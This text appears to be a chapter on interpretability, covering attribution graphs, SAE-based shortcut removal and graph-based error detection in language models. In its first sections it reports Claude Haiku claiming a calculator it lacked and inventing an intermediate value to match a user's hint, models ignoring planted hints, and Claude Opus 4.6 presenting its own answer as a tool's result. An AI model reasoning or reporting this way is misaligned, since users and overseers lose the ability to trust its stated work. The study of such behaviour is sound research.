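A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, can mislead more seriously than Haiku's explanation about carrying, because people use it to check the answer. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% rely on it as an account of the model's actual computation. Lindsey and colleagues used graphs to check Haiku's written reasoning on two calculations, one it can do and one it can't.

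The first problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed Haiku computing the square root of 64, matching its written steps. The other problem required the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. Without a hint, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that it was probably guessing, but they could not rule out that their method had missed a computation.

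They then added that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. In its written steps, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which it would then multiply by 5. According to the graph, Haiku got 0.8 by dividing the 4 in the user's hint by the 5 in the coming multiplication. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so a reader checking the steps would have had little reason to suspect that Haiku had worked backward from the hint.

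Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and dividing by 5 moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. When the researchers varied the hint, Haiku's reasoning on the cosine problem consistently arrived at the answer the user suggested. On the square root problem, it always reached the correct answer, though with some second-guessing.

Varying the hint is enough to show that the answer depended on it, and this requires no access to the model's internals. The graph also shows the step at which the hint entered. Haiku made up the intermediate value to fit the hint, rather than actually calculating it and changing only the final answer. Checking whether each written step follows from the last would therefore not expose the problem.

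The graph did not explain why Haiku used the hint. Features for flattering users or following hints may have directed its attention to the hint, but the method does not explain what determines attention. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they would find, and they describe the example as somewhat artificial, so it is weak evidence of how well graphs would work in an audit where the investigators did not already suspect a specific problem.

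Newer models also often fail to acknowledge hints. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an answer planted in the prompt only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They note an objection that such tests can overstate the problem.

Graphs don't always show whether a model's stated reason was the real one. In one medical case, Haiku suggested asking a tired, breathless patient about chest pain, and justified this by listing heart conditions that the answer could reveal. Its graph contained features for those conditions, but features for one of them, acute coronary syndrome, received only weak input from the patient's symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether Haiku had weighed the possible diagnoses against each other or had been influenced by how dangerous that syndrome is.

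### A misreported tool result in Claude Opus 4.6

Laboratories have begun to use attribution graphs when testing new models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing report released with the model in February 2026, describes a case in which a software tool returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and the model said that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active in the transcript, which raised the possibility that the model meant to deceive.

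The graph led Anthropic to a more benign explanation. Opus 4.6 had already computed 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. As it wrote its report, attention to the tool's output promoted an answer ending in 92, but the model wrote 491 because attention to its earlier computation promoted an answer ending in 91 more strongly. The deception features became active only after the model had written the number, so they could not have caused that answer.

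This is a good example of a graph separating a feature that is merely present from one that contributes to the output. But the system card describes no intervention on either path, such as suppressing the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the model then reports 492. It also explains only where the number came from, not why the model presented its own answer as the tool's even though, by Anthropic's account, it then recognised the discrepancy.

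Researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme have since urged caution about causal claims of this sort. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, then made the edit to check. Agents that could use one of three tools for reading the model's activations, including an SAE, as well as the transcript predicted no better than agents that saw only the transcript.

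The tools' output usually contained both the cue and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. Attribution graphs were not among the tools, and they might do better because their arrows are meant to show that causal link. Karvonen and colleagues also criticise most case studies in system cards for not reporting what a careful reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, and this criticism applies to graphs as well.

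### Results from open models

Independent groups have rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports a cross-layer transcoder with 59% token accuracy, in line with Anthropic's results. The joint report by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath covers work on Gemma 2 2B, Llama and Qwen3-4B. It describes graphs that are generally sensible but incomplete, and in many cases error nodes blocked the important paths. The behaviours researchers could study in these small models were also often simpler than Haiku's.

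Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained transcoders to reproduce only the changes that reasoning training made to a model's MLP layers. They then used attribution graphs to trace words of hesitation, such as "wait", in the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. These words depended on about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Removing the features from the replacement model shortened its responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the original model also shortened its responses but slightly reduced accuracy. Much of the hesitation, which resembles a model checking its work, was apparently unnecessary for reaching the answer.

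*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a search through 1,000 graphs of Gemma 2 2B completing sentences from Wikipedia. A language model rated the graphs and selected ten for people to review, and the reviewers found two of them interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. Neither graph concerned a mistake. The share of interesting graphs isn't directly comparable with the Haiku study's one in four, because Lindsey and colleagues chose prompts that they wanted to understand, while nobody had picked the Wikipedia sentences for the behaviour they produced.

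## Finding a shortcut in a classifier and removing it

A shortcut affects a model's answers to many inputs, so a sparse feature circuit, which averages over a dataset, is better for studying one than the graph of a single prompt. Marks and colleagues built such a circuit for a classifier that tells professors from nurses, and used it to remove the classifier's reliance on gender.

### The indirect effect of a feature

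The method first makes SAE features part of the model's computation by replacing each internal vector with the sum of its active features, a constant and the SAE's error. This sum equals the original vector, so the output stays the same, but researchers can now change each feature separately.

They then measure a feature's indirect effect, a term from the statistics of causation for the part of an input's effect that passes through an intermediate quantity. For matched pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", this is the effect of patching the feature's value from one input into the other. Biographies don't come in such pairs, so for the classifier Marks and colleagues set the feature to zero:

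indirect effect = *m*(biography, with *a* = 0) − *m*(biography)

Here *a* is the feature's activity and *m* is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, so a positive effect means the classifier does worse without the feature. But the correct labels come from the training data, in which every nurse is a woman. A feature for "she" can therefore look just as useful as a feature for ward work, and an analyst can't tell from the size of the effect which is the shortcut.

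Measuring each effect exactly would take too many runs. A quick estimate multiplies the slope of *m* at the feature's actual value by the change in that value, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing's attribution method also does. This fails when the slope changes between the old and new values. Suppose a feature has a value of 10 and raises *m* by 1 per unit up to a value of 4.5, but has no effect above that. Setting it to zero lowers *m* by 4.5, but the estimated effect is zero because the slope at 10 is zero.

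Marks and colleagues found the quick estimate accurate for most features but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients, which averages the slope at ten evenly spaced points between the new value and the actual one. In the example, these points are the whole numbers from 0 to 9. The slope is 1 at five of them and 0 at the other five, so it averages 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 × (0 − 10) = −5, close to the true −4.5. This takes more computation, partly because the method can't handle two features in the same pass if one affects the other.

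### From effects to a circuit

The method sums each feature's effects across all token positions in a biography, averages these totals over the dataset, and keeps the features whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. Each feature appears only once in the resulting circuit, so the circuit can show that pronouns matter but not which pronoun in a biography mattered most.

An arrow's score is the estimated effect on the output that passes from the earlier feature through the later one:

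arrow effect = slope of *m* with respect to the later feature × slope of the later feature with respect to the earlier one × change in the earlier feature

The residual stream at one layer affects the next layer's residual stream both directly and through the attention and MLP outputs in between. The indirect routes have their own arrows, so the method subtracts their effects from the direct arrow to avoid counting them twice. A second threshold then removes weak arrows. For the biography circuit, Marks and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for arrows. In a separate study of grammar, they adjusted the node threshold to get circuits small enough to label by hand.

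### Removing features by their meaning

SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) uses such a circuit to repair a classifier. A person inspects each feature in the circuit and ablates those they judge irrelevant to the task. The last step, retraining the classifier's final layer on the original data, is optional.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT in a worst case, where the training set contained only male professors and female nurses. No example could therefore teach the classifier to use profession rather than gender. Most methods for removing shortcuts need some labelled examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as biographies of male nurses. SHIFT instead relies on a person who understands the task to supply the reason for calling a cue illegitimate, which is one of the requirements for an explanation listed earlier.

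The classifier averaged Pythia-70M's internal vectors over all the tokens in a biography, then applied a linear formula to the result. Training changed only this formula. The circuit contained 67 features, many of which responded to gendered pronouns or names. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including one that responds to words about women in biographies and promotes "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that responds to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

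People can make these judgements only if they understand the features. Raters gave influential features in this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 36.0 for influential neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI alignment, so other people might have found the features harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues tried to run SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

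They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They ran the same experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, where they judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant. The table's columns show how often the answer matched the person's profession, how often it matched their gender, and the profession accuracy for the group where it was lowest. Each cell gives the percentage for Pythia-70M, then for Gemma 2 2B. An ideal classifier would match gender 50% of the time.

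| Method | Profession (Pythia / Gemma) | Gender (Pythia / Gemma) | Worst group (Pythia / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 / 67.7 | 87.4 / 81.9 | 24.4 / 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 / 67.3 | 87.5 / 82.3 | 24.4 / 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 54.0 / 51.5 | 76.0 / 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 95.0 | 52.0 / 52.4 | 89.0 / 92.9 |
| Features ranked by measured effect | 88.5 / 80.8 | 54.3 / 53.7 | 62.9 / 56.7 |
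| Neurons ranked by measured effect | 75.5 / 65.1 | 73.2 / 84.3 | 41.5 / 5.6 |
| Classifier based on task keywords | 83.3 / 90.2 | 60.1 / 50.1 | 67.7 / 86.7 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 95.0 | 49.4 / 50.6 | 91.9 / 93.1 |

Since the four groups are equal in size, the profession and gender figures together show where the original Pythia classifier made its errors. It was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the time on female professors and male nurses. SHIFT raised the second figure to about 84% but lowered the first to about 92%.

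Retraining improved the results further, even though it used the same biased data that had created the shortcut. This was probably because the ablation left little information about gender in the model's vectors, so the final layer had to use other information to fit the training labels. Retraining mattered most for Gemma, where ablating almost the whole circuit had also damaged the model's ability to recognise professions.

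### Human judgement and measured influence

Marks and colleagues compared the human selection with one based only on measured effects. They ranked the circuit's features by how much each contributed to the classifier's gender accuracy on balanced data, then ablated the top 55. This method had an unfair advantage because it used balanced data, which is unavailable in the worst case. It gave nearly the same profession and gender accuracies as the human selection, but its accuracy on the hardest group was much lower, at 62.9% against 76.0%.

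On this measure, judging what features meant worked better than ranking them by influence. This may be because some features carry information about both gender and profession. Selecting features by their effect on gender accuracy can lead to removing such a feature even if the classifier needs it to recognise professions.

However, the 62.9% may be too low. With four equal groups, the ranking's other two accuracies imply an average of 84.2% for female professors and male nurses, so neither group could score below 68.4%. The figures may come from different samples, or one of them may be wrong, so the true gap could be smaller than 13 points. On Gemma, the ranking also scored higher than the human selection, at 56.7% versus 50.0%. The experiment is good evidence that people can choose useful features without balanced data, but only weak evidence that they choose better ones than a ranking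 would.

Marks and colleagues also had an advantage when they judged the features, because they had designed the training set and knew which shortcut to look for. Gender is easy to name and recognise, too. A fairer test of discovery would give the circuit to people who did not know how the training data was biased.

The repair made little use of the graph's structure. The circuit provided a shortlist of influential features, and a person chose among them by reading their labels and examples. Neither step required the arrows between features. SHIFT's success is therefore evidence that SAE features are useful for removing a shortcut, but only weak evidence that the circuit correctly describes how those features interact.

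### When the dictionary lacks the right features

SHIFT can only remove what the SAE has isolated. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) showed this in *Decoding Dark Matter* by cutting SAEs for Pythia-70M to an eighth of their features. With the smaller SAEs, worst-group accuracy after ablation was 48.6%, down from 76.0%. Retraining raised it only to 57.1%, and the classifier's answers still matched gender 69% of the time. This was presumably because much of the information about gender was now in the SAEs' errors, which the ablation didn't remove.

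Muhamed and colleagues also trained the SAEs further on text similar to the biographies. With the full number of features, this raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining the classifier, but by only half a point with retraining. Some of the gain without retraining may come from a different way of choosing features, since Muhamed and colleagues used balanced data, while their baseline figures are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained by human judgement. The further training helped far more when the original SAEs lacked features. After the classifier was retrained, the cut-down version reached 88.5% with the specialised training and 57.1% without it.

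### Simpler ways to get the same result

The biography task may not need a feature circuit. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, an Alignment Forum post, reports experiments with the same data and Pythia model. Ablating only the 10 chosen features located just after the embedding, where the vectors represent little more than individual words, gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the 76.0% from ablating all 55. Ablating the other 45 gave 58.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing information about which words were present, rather than information the model computed from them.

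An even simpler method was to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training. A classifier reading an early layer of Pythia-70M then reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that some gender bias survived a similar deletion, but deletion was enough for this choice between two professions. Deletion worked less well when the classifier read the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used, reaching 86.5% accuracy overall.

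Deleting words requires knowing the shortcut in advance. SHIFT has the advantage that reading a circuit can reveal the shortcut, though a list of the words that most affect the classifier might have revealed this one too. The post objects to the task rather than the method, and recommends testing SHIFT on concepts that depend on more than individual words, such as whether a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) favours correct answers or merely agreeable ones.

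Marks and colleagues had in mind a similar case, in which human approval and good behaviour always coincide in the training data, so no labelled example can show a model which of them to pursue. However, deciding whether a feature represents approval or good behaviour would probably be much harder than recognising a feature for "she".

The keyword method in the table takes the opposite approach to SHIFT. A person lists words for the intended task, in this case 20, including "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation". The classifier's only inputs are the similarities between a biography's internal vector and the vector for each word. On Gemma, this method did much better than SHIFT without retraining, but it did worse than SHIFT with retraining on both models. It suits cases where the legitimate evidence is easier to list than the possible shortcuts.

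### Switching off the heads that read an actor's name

A repair can target attention heads instead of features. Eshuijs and colleagues taught GPT-2 to associate one actor's name with positive film reviews and another's with negative ones. Only about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews contained these names. Even so, inserting the misleading name into a test review lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When 1% of the training reviews contained the names, the drop was 72 points.

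To locate the shortcut, the researchers patched one component at a time with activations from a run that used a neutral name of the same length. Three attention heads in the last two layers had the largest direct effects, especially one in the final layer.

Eshuijs and colleagues describe these heads as making a premature decision. The heads are in late layers, but they copy information from the position of the name, where GPT-2 has processed only the text up to that point. In "Morgan Freeman stars, but I dozed off", for instance, such a head could copy information favoring "positive" from the name, regardless of the words that follow.

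As a check, they ran the test reviews with neutral names but set the activations along the path they had found to the values that the negative actor's name had produced. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. The path therefore carries much of the shortcut's effect, but a substantial part must come through other paths.

The same heads can help find shortcuts in new text. Eshuijs and colleagues score each token as

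token score = sum over the selected heads of (attention to the token × preference for a label that the head copies from it)

This takes one run of the model, while LIME, a common method that makes many small changes to the text and measures how the output changes, took 3,000. The new scores separated the planted names from neutral names more clearly than LIME's did. They were also better at picking out ratings such as "4/10", a known shortcut in film reviews that the researchers had not planted. Whether a rating counts as a shortcut depends on the task. A rating is good evidence of the reviewer's opinion, but a model that relies on it may not have learned to interpret the rest of the review.

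Switching off the three heads reduced the average loss from misleading names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than a point. But the average hides a difference between the two names:

| Review and name | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy after, with original name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review, negative actor | 62.9 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| Negative review, positive actor | 31.6 | 61.8 | 73.1 |

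The repair almost eliminated the effect of the negative actor's name, but the positive actor's name still caused an 11-point drop. The researchers had searched for the heads using positive reviews that contained the negative actor's name, so the effect of the positive actor's name may depend partly on components they didn't switch off.

Removing whole heads worked here because this classifier hardly needed them for anything else. In a model with many uses, the same heads could be important for other tasks. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that later heads can compensate for the missing ones and suggest that more complex shortcuts may need more precise edits.

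### Automated judges and larger models

Reading features by hand is manageable for 67 of them but not for thousands. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave Claude the five passages that most activated each feature and the five tokens the feature most promoted. Claude then rated how closely the feature related to gender, profession and other concepts.

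The judge's ratings agreed only moderately with people's, scoring 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying its disagreements with 60 human ratings. Its most common mistake was to miss a connection between a feature and a concept. In SHIFT, this could lead it to discard a feature that the classifier needs.

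Karvonen, Rager and colleagues were mainly interested in comparing SAEs, and they score each one by how much of the possible improvement it allows:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this measure, the human selections by Marks and colleagues would score 0.86 on Pythia-70M and 0.30 on Gemma 2 2B without retraining. The researchers calculated scores with and without the judge, on biographies and on product reviews where the rating was tied to the type of product. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.81, so leaving out the judge usually gave a similar ranking of SAEs. The judge is therefore less important for comparing SAEs, but this doesn't establish that a repair without human or automated judgement would be equally safe.

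The study did not try to outperform standard concept erasure, which uses labelled examples to find and remove the directions that represent a concept such as gender. It leaves open whether SAEs are worth the extra effort when such labels exist. Other researchers have since adopted the task as a benchmark for SAEs. *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, uses it on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B to test a new way of training SAEs. A higher score means that an SAE separates a known shortcut from the intended signal more cleanly, so the benchmark measures SAE quality more than the ability to discover an unknown shortcut.

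Removing all of a model's knowledge of gender would be too crude for many uses. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether ablating SAE features in Gemma 2 9B could reduce stereotypes while preserving the model's ability to recognise demographic groups. The best way to choose features depended on the bias. Ablating features chosen by their estimated effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising the demographics associated with names. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by correlation worked better.

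### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Researchers created the biography and actor-name shortcuts deliberately, so they knew what a successful repair should remove. Ravuru and Srivastava instead searched for shortcuts in existing datasets, using changes to the text rather than internal features. In their method, a language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes patterns as short code tests, such as whether a sentence contains "never". The method keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, and edits the pattern out to see whether the prediction changes.

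For each pattern that passes, the code groups the training examples by label and by whether they contain the pattern. Retraining the classifier's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group weakens the shortcut. This raised accuracy by up to 12.58 points on the sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues designed to make word overlap an unreliable cue. On a dataset of toxic comments, worst-group accuracy reached 70.1%, matching a method that used human labels for the demographic groups mentioned in the comments.

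In film-review sentiment classifiers, the search found patterns that correlated with the labels, but none that the classifiers depended on. Rebalancing the data on those patterns did not help, which supports testing whether a classifier depends on a pattern before attempting a repair.

This approach can't replace SHIFT in the worst case that Marks and colleagues studied, where the training set has no male nurses or female professors. Both the check for overuse and the retraining need examples where the cue and the label disagree. Someone would have to collect such examples, delete the gendered words, or inspect the features and judge which ones the classifier should not use.

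## Detecting errors from the shape of the graph

An expert can take hours to read one attribution graph, so reading one for every step of a long answer is impractical. Some researchers have therefore trained software to judge graphs by their overall shape, such as how many nodes they have and how densely the nodes connect. Tan and colleagues found that failures don't form clear groups by shape, but telling wrong steps from right ones is easier than grouping failures.

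*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) introduces Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), a method for detecting errors from the shape of the graph, and applies it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024.

### How CRV works

CRV has four stages:

1. Train a per-layer transcoder for each of the model's 32 MLP layers and put it in that layer's place.
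2. For each step of the model's written reasoning, such as "5 + 9 = 14", draw an attribution graph from the end of the step.
3. Prune the graph to the parts that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, and summarise it as a list of numbers.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is right.

The list contains three families of statistics. Global statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token, and how evenly probability is spread over the candidate tokens. Node statistics describe how active and influential the features are and which layers they come from. Topological statistics describe how the arrows are arranged, such as the share of possible arrows that are present and the length of the shortest path from an input token to the output.

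The researchers trained the classifier on steps labelled correct or incorrect. For Boolean and arithmetic problems, which they generated themselves, a larger language model judged each step. They also had Llama restate the expression after each step, and a program checked whether its value had changed. They kept only the steps on which both checks agreed. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they used only the larger model's judgement.

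People who relabelled about 700 of the generated steps agreed with the larger model on 84% of them and with each other on 87%. Most disagreements were about steps that came after a mistake, because a calculation can be correct in itself but start from a wrong number. Zhao and colleagues therefore discarded everything after the first wrong step in each solution.

### Better ranking, but many false alarms

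The main measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect detector gives 100. CRV had a higher AUROC than every method the researchers compared it with:

| Task | Wrong steps | CRV | Best other method | Right steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
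| Boolean | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 | 80% |

The best of the other methods used only the model's output scores. Probes, small classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors, scored 53–56, little better than guessing.

Wrong steps are rare, which lowers precision, the share of flagged steps that are wrong. Of 100,000 Boolean steps, about 200 would be wrong. To catch 190 of them, CRV would also flag about 79,000 right steps, so only one flag in about 420 would be correct. For arithmetic, one flag in 33 would be correct. For GSM8K, it would be one in 13, hardly better than the one in 15 expected from checking steps at random. A stricter threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more errors. The Boolean result also depends on few examples, because the test set, a fifth of the data, would contain only about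 50 wrong steps.

A detector trained on one task did much worse on the others. When trained on arithmetic, CRV scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below the 62.55 from output scores alone. When trained on Boolean problems, it scored 44.37 on GSM8K, which is worse than guessing. A detector trained on all three tasks recovered most of the performance, scoring 65.18 on Boolean problems, 90.51 on arithmetic and 70.62 on GSM8K.

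Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways. The weak transfer is evidence against the idea that CRV only measures general uncertainty, which should look similar across tasks. However, transfer would also be weak if the classifier had learned quirks of each dataset.

Of CRV's three families of graph statistics, the topological ones, which describe how the arrows are arranged, contributed least. On arithmetic, removing them lowered AUROC from 92.47 to 90.89, while removing only the global statistics lowered it to 89.62 and removing only the node statistics lowered it to 88.31. The families overlap, so the small drop doesn't prove that topology contains little information, but most of CRV's performance evidently doesn't depend on it.

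### Two repaired calculations

Zhao and colleagues tried to correct two mistakes to test whether the signs of error they had found were related to the cause. In one, Llama was given 7*((5+9)+7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the second 7, and ended with 105 instead of 147. CRV flagged the multiplication. The statistics that mattered most to the classifier pointed to an unusually active feature in a late layer, which the researchers traced to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set the last-layer feature to zero, Llama wrote 14 + 7 = 21 as its next step and reached 147.

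The other repair amplified a multiplication feature. For −(5+(4*9)), Llama had originally reached 41 and then calculated −1 − 41 = −42. After the repair, it multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

In the first case, the feature was a cause of the mistake. But a last-layer feature can act only by changing the scores of next tokens, because no layers come after it. If this one promotes words for multiplying, silencing it makes multiplication less likely even when it is the right next step. Agarwal and colleagues found this problem with the "minus" direction, which flipped correct signs as well as wrong ones. The repair also doesn't explain why the feature was so active before Llama had finished with the brackets, which someone debugging the model would want to know.

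Two selected repairs cannot show how often the method works. Testing it properly would require a success rate over many flagged errors, a test on steps where multiplication is correct, and a comparison with silencing other influential features. Zhao and colleagues present the repairs as a proof of concept and as evidence that the graph's signs of error are involved in causing errors. But the interventions changed only single features, and no experiment changed a graph's density or path lengths to see whether the error went away.

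### Answers drawn from retrieved documents

Many systems search for documents and ask a language model to answer from them. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, used attribution graphs to study why these answers are often wrong. Their questions came from three datasets and required facts from several passages. For each dataset, they took 500 right and 500 wrong answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct. A second language model judged which answers were right.

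They combined the features at each token into one node and compared the graphs on six measures. One of these, PageRank, scores a node highly if other high-scoring nodes point to it.

| Measure | Right answers, compared with wrong ones |
|---|---|
| Longest path along the arrows | Longer |
| Average number of arrows per node | Higher |
| Share of possible arrows that are present | Higher |
| Share of node triples with no arrows among them | Lower |
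| Share of triples in which two nodes point to the third | Higher |
| Highest PageRank of any node | Lower |

Right answers also relied more on the middle layers. Guo and colleagues describe successful reasoning as deep and well connected, and failures as shallow and dominated by a few nodes. They then trained a neural network on half of the graphs to recognise wrong answers and tested it on the other half. On average, the network was 11.53% more accurate than Llama was when asked whether its own answer was correct.

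That comparison is weak because the network had learned from 500 labelled graphs per dataset, while Llama's self-judgement had no such training and used a fixed cut-off. Self-judgement was also the only alternative tested, so the result doesn't show that graphs are better than, for example, a probe trained on the same 500 answers.

Guo and colleagues looked for the cause in 667 questions whose documents mixed useful passages with distracting ones. In wrong answers, less of the attribution ran between words of the question, and more ran from the question to parts of the answer taken from the documents. They interpret this as a shortcut in which the model picks text that superficially matches the question instead of working out what the question requires. But their measure adds up the arrows between all pairs of tokens in two groups, so an answer that copies more text from the documents adds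 more pairs to the total. The difference may therefore partly reflect what the wrong answers contain rather than how the model produced them.

Failures in diffusion language models did not show this pattern. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used puzzles with a known chain of relevant facts to test whether errors occur when attribution moves to distracting facts. Attribution was about as well focused on the relevant chain in 69 failures as in 286 successes. This doesn't refute the diagnosis, because diffusion models generate text differently from Llama, but it shows that a model can get a question wrong while drawing on the right facts.

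Guo and colleagues acted on their diagnosis by changing Llama's attention as it answered. In the lower layers, they multiplied attention among the question's words by 1.5 and attention to the documents by 0.5. In higher layers, they multiplied the question's influence on the answer by 1.5. Accuracy on the 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 questions. In one example, Llama had to name the character a singer played in a film. It gave the singer's name before the change and the character's name afterward.

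The gain is evidence that attention affects these errors, but it is weaker evidence for the specific diagnosis, because the researchers tested the changes on the same questions where they had found the pattern. They also report no comparison with random attention changes of similar size and no separate tests of the three changes. Reducing attention to long, distracting documents might have helped for reasons unrelated to how well the model understood the question.

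The comparison of graph shapes also has gaps. Guo and colleagues balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers, but they report no control for question difficulty or answer length. They also did not require the documents in the main comparison to contain the necessary evidence, so some graphs of wrong answers may look fragmented because there was no evidence to connect.

Length could easily enter through the six measures. If a graph has *n* nodes, then

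average arrows per node / share of possible arrows present = 2 × (*n* − 1)

A classifier given both quantities can therefore compute the size of the graph, which depends on how much text the graph covers. If wrong answers tend to be longer or shorter than right ones, the classifier could separate them by graph size alone.

### Lines of code

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied much the same method as CRV to computer code, drawing one graph per line. Zheng Zhao, lead author of the CRV paper, also co-wrote this one. Gemma 2 2B wrote the code for short programming tasks in three languages. AUROC was 79.89 for Python, 68.06 for Java and 72.21 for C++, compared with 51.42, 57.52 and 59.07 for the best other methods. Detectors trained on one language scored only 53–62 on another, although the tasks were equivalent.

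The labels make these results hard to interpret. GPT-4o labeled the code under instructions to mark a line wrong if it broke the task's requirements, and to mark every later line wrong too. A harmless final line such as "return result" counts as an error if an earlier line was wrong. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labeled wrong, whatever happens inside the model.

A made-up dataset shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose every program has ten lines, a third of the programs contain a fault, and the first fault is equally likely on any line. About 18% of lines then count as wrong, as in the Python data. Ranking the lines by line number alone would give an AUROC of 68. Real programs vary more, but line number is an obvious baseline, and He and colleagues do not report it.

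They found that detection improved with length, from an AUROC of about 80 on short Python programs to nearly 92 on programs of about 30 lines. They attribute this to richer internal activity in longer code. A simpler possible explanation is the labelling rule, since a long program has more room for early lines to be right and late lines to be wrong.

The paper also describes repairing Gemma's code for a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. One line set the upper limit to the midpoint instead of just below it, so the program could loop forever. When the researchers silenced a feature they interpret as a "greedy matching" habit, Gemma wrote the correct line. The repair has the same limits as those to Llama's arithmetic, because the paper gives one chosen case, with no success rate and no other feature silenced for comparison.

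### Length, position and difficulty

A detector can work well by picking up something that merely accompanies errors. Hard problems lead to more errors and may also lead to longer texts, less certain outputs and larger graphs. A detector that relied on the graph's shape would then be using a shortcut, as the biography classifier did with gender.

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV separately on arithmetic problems with five, seven and ten operations, and it kept its advantage at each level. The number of operations in a problem therefore can't account for the whole result. But steps within the same problem also differ in length, position and difficulty, and this test doesn't control for those differences.

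One of CRV's more predictive statistics, the total number of active features in a graph, is probably close to a measure of text length. CRV's transcoders keep the 128 most active features in each layer for every token. With 32 layers, that makes 4,096 active features per token, so the total should be roughly 4,096 times the number of tokens in the text. Zhao and colleagues list this total among five statistics that clearly separated right from wrong steps on GSM8K. The probes they used for comparison could not easily have detected length, because their input was an average over the tokens of a step.

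Some steps are correct by definition, because the labelling instructions for GSM8K count opening phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step" as correct. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graphs' statistics, wrong steps fell within part of the area that correct steps covered, and some of the remaining area contained only correct steps. They call this a "zone of computational integrity", but it may partly consist of opening phrases and other steps in which nothing could go wrong. Such steps are unlikely to explain most of the result unless the probes were badly trained, because probes should also have been able to recognise these phrases, yet they did poorly.

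Research on other detectors gives good reason to check these explanations. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) graphed how the written steps in an answer depend on each other. Simple statistics of these graphs, including node count and density, predicted correctness less well than the length of the answer. A neural network that processed the whole graph predicted it better than length, by 3.4 to 7.8 percentage points. Shape can therefore contain information that length does not, at least in graphs of written text, but the kind of summary that CRV uses may not capture it.

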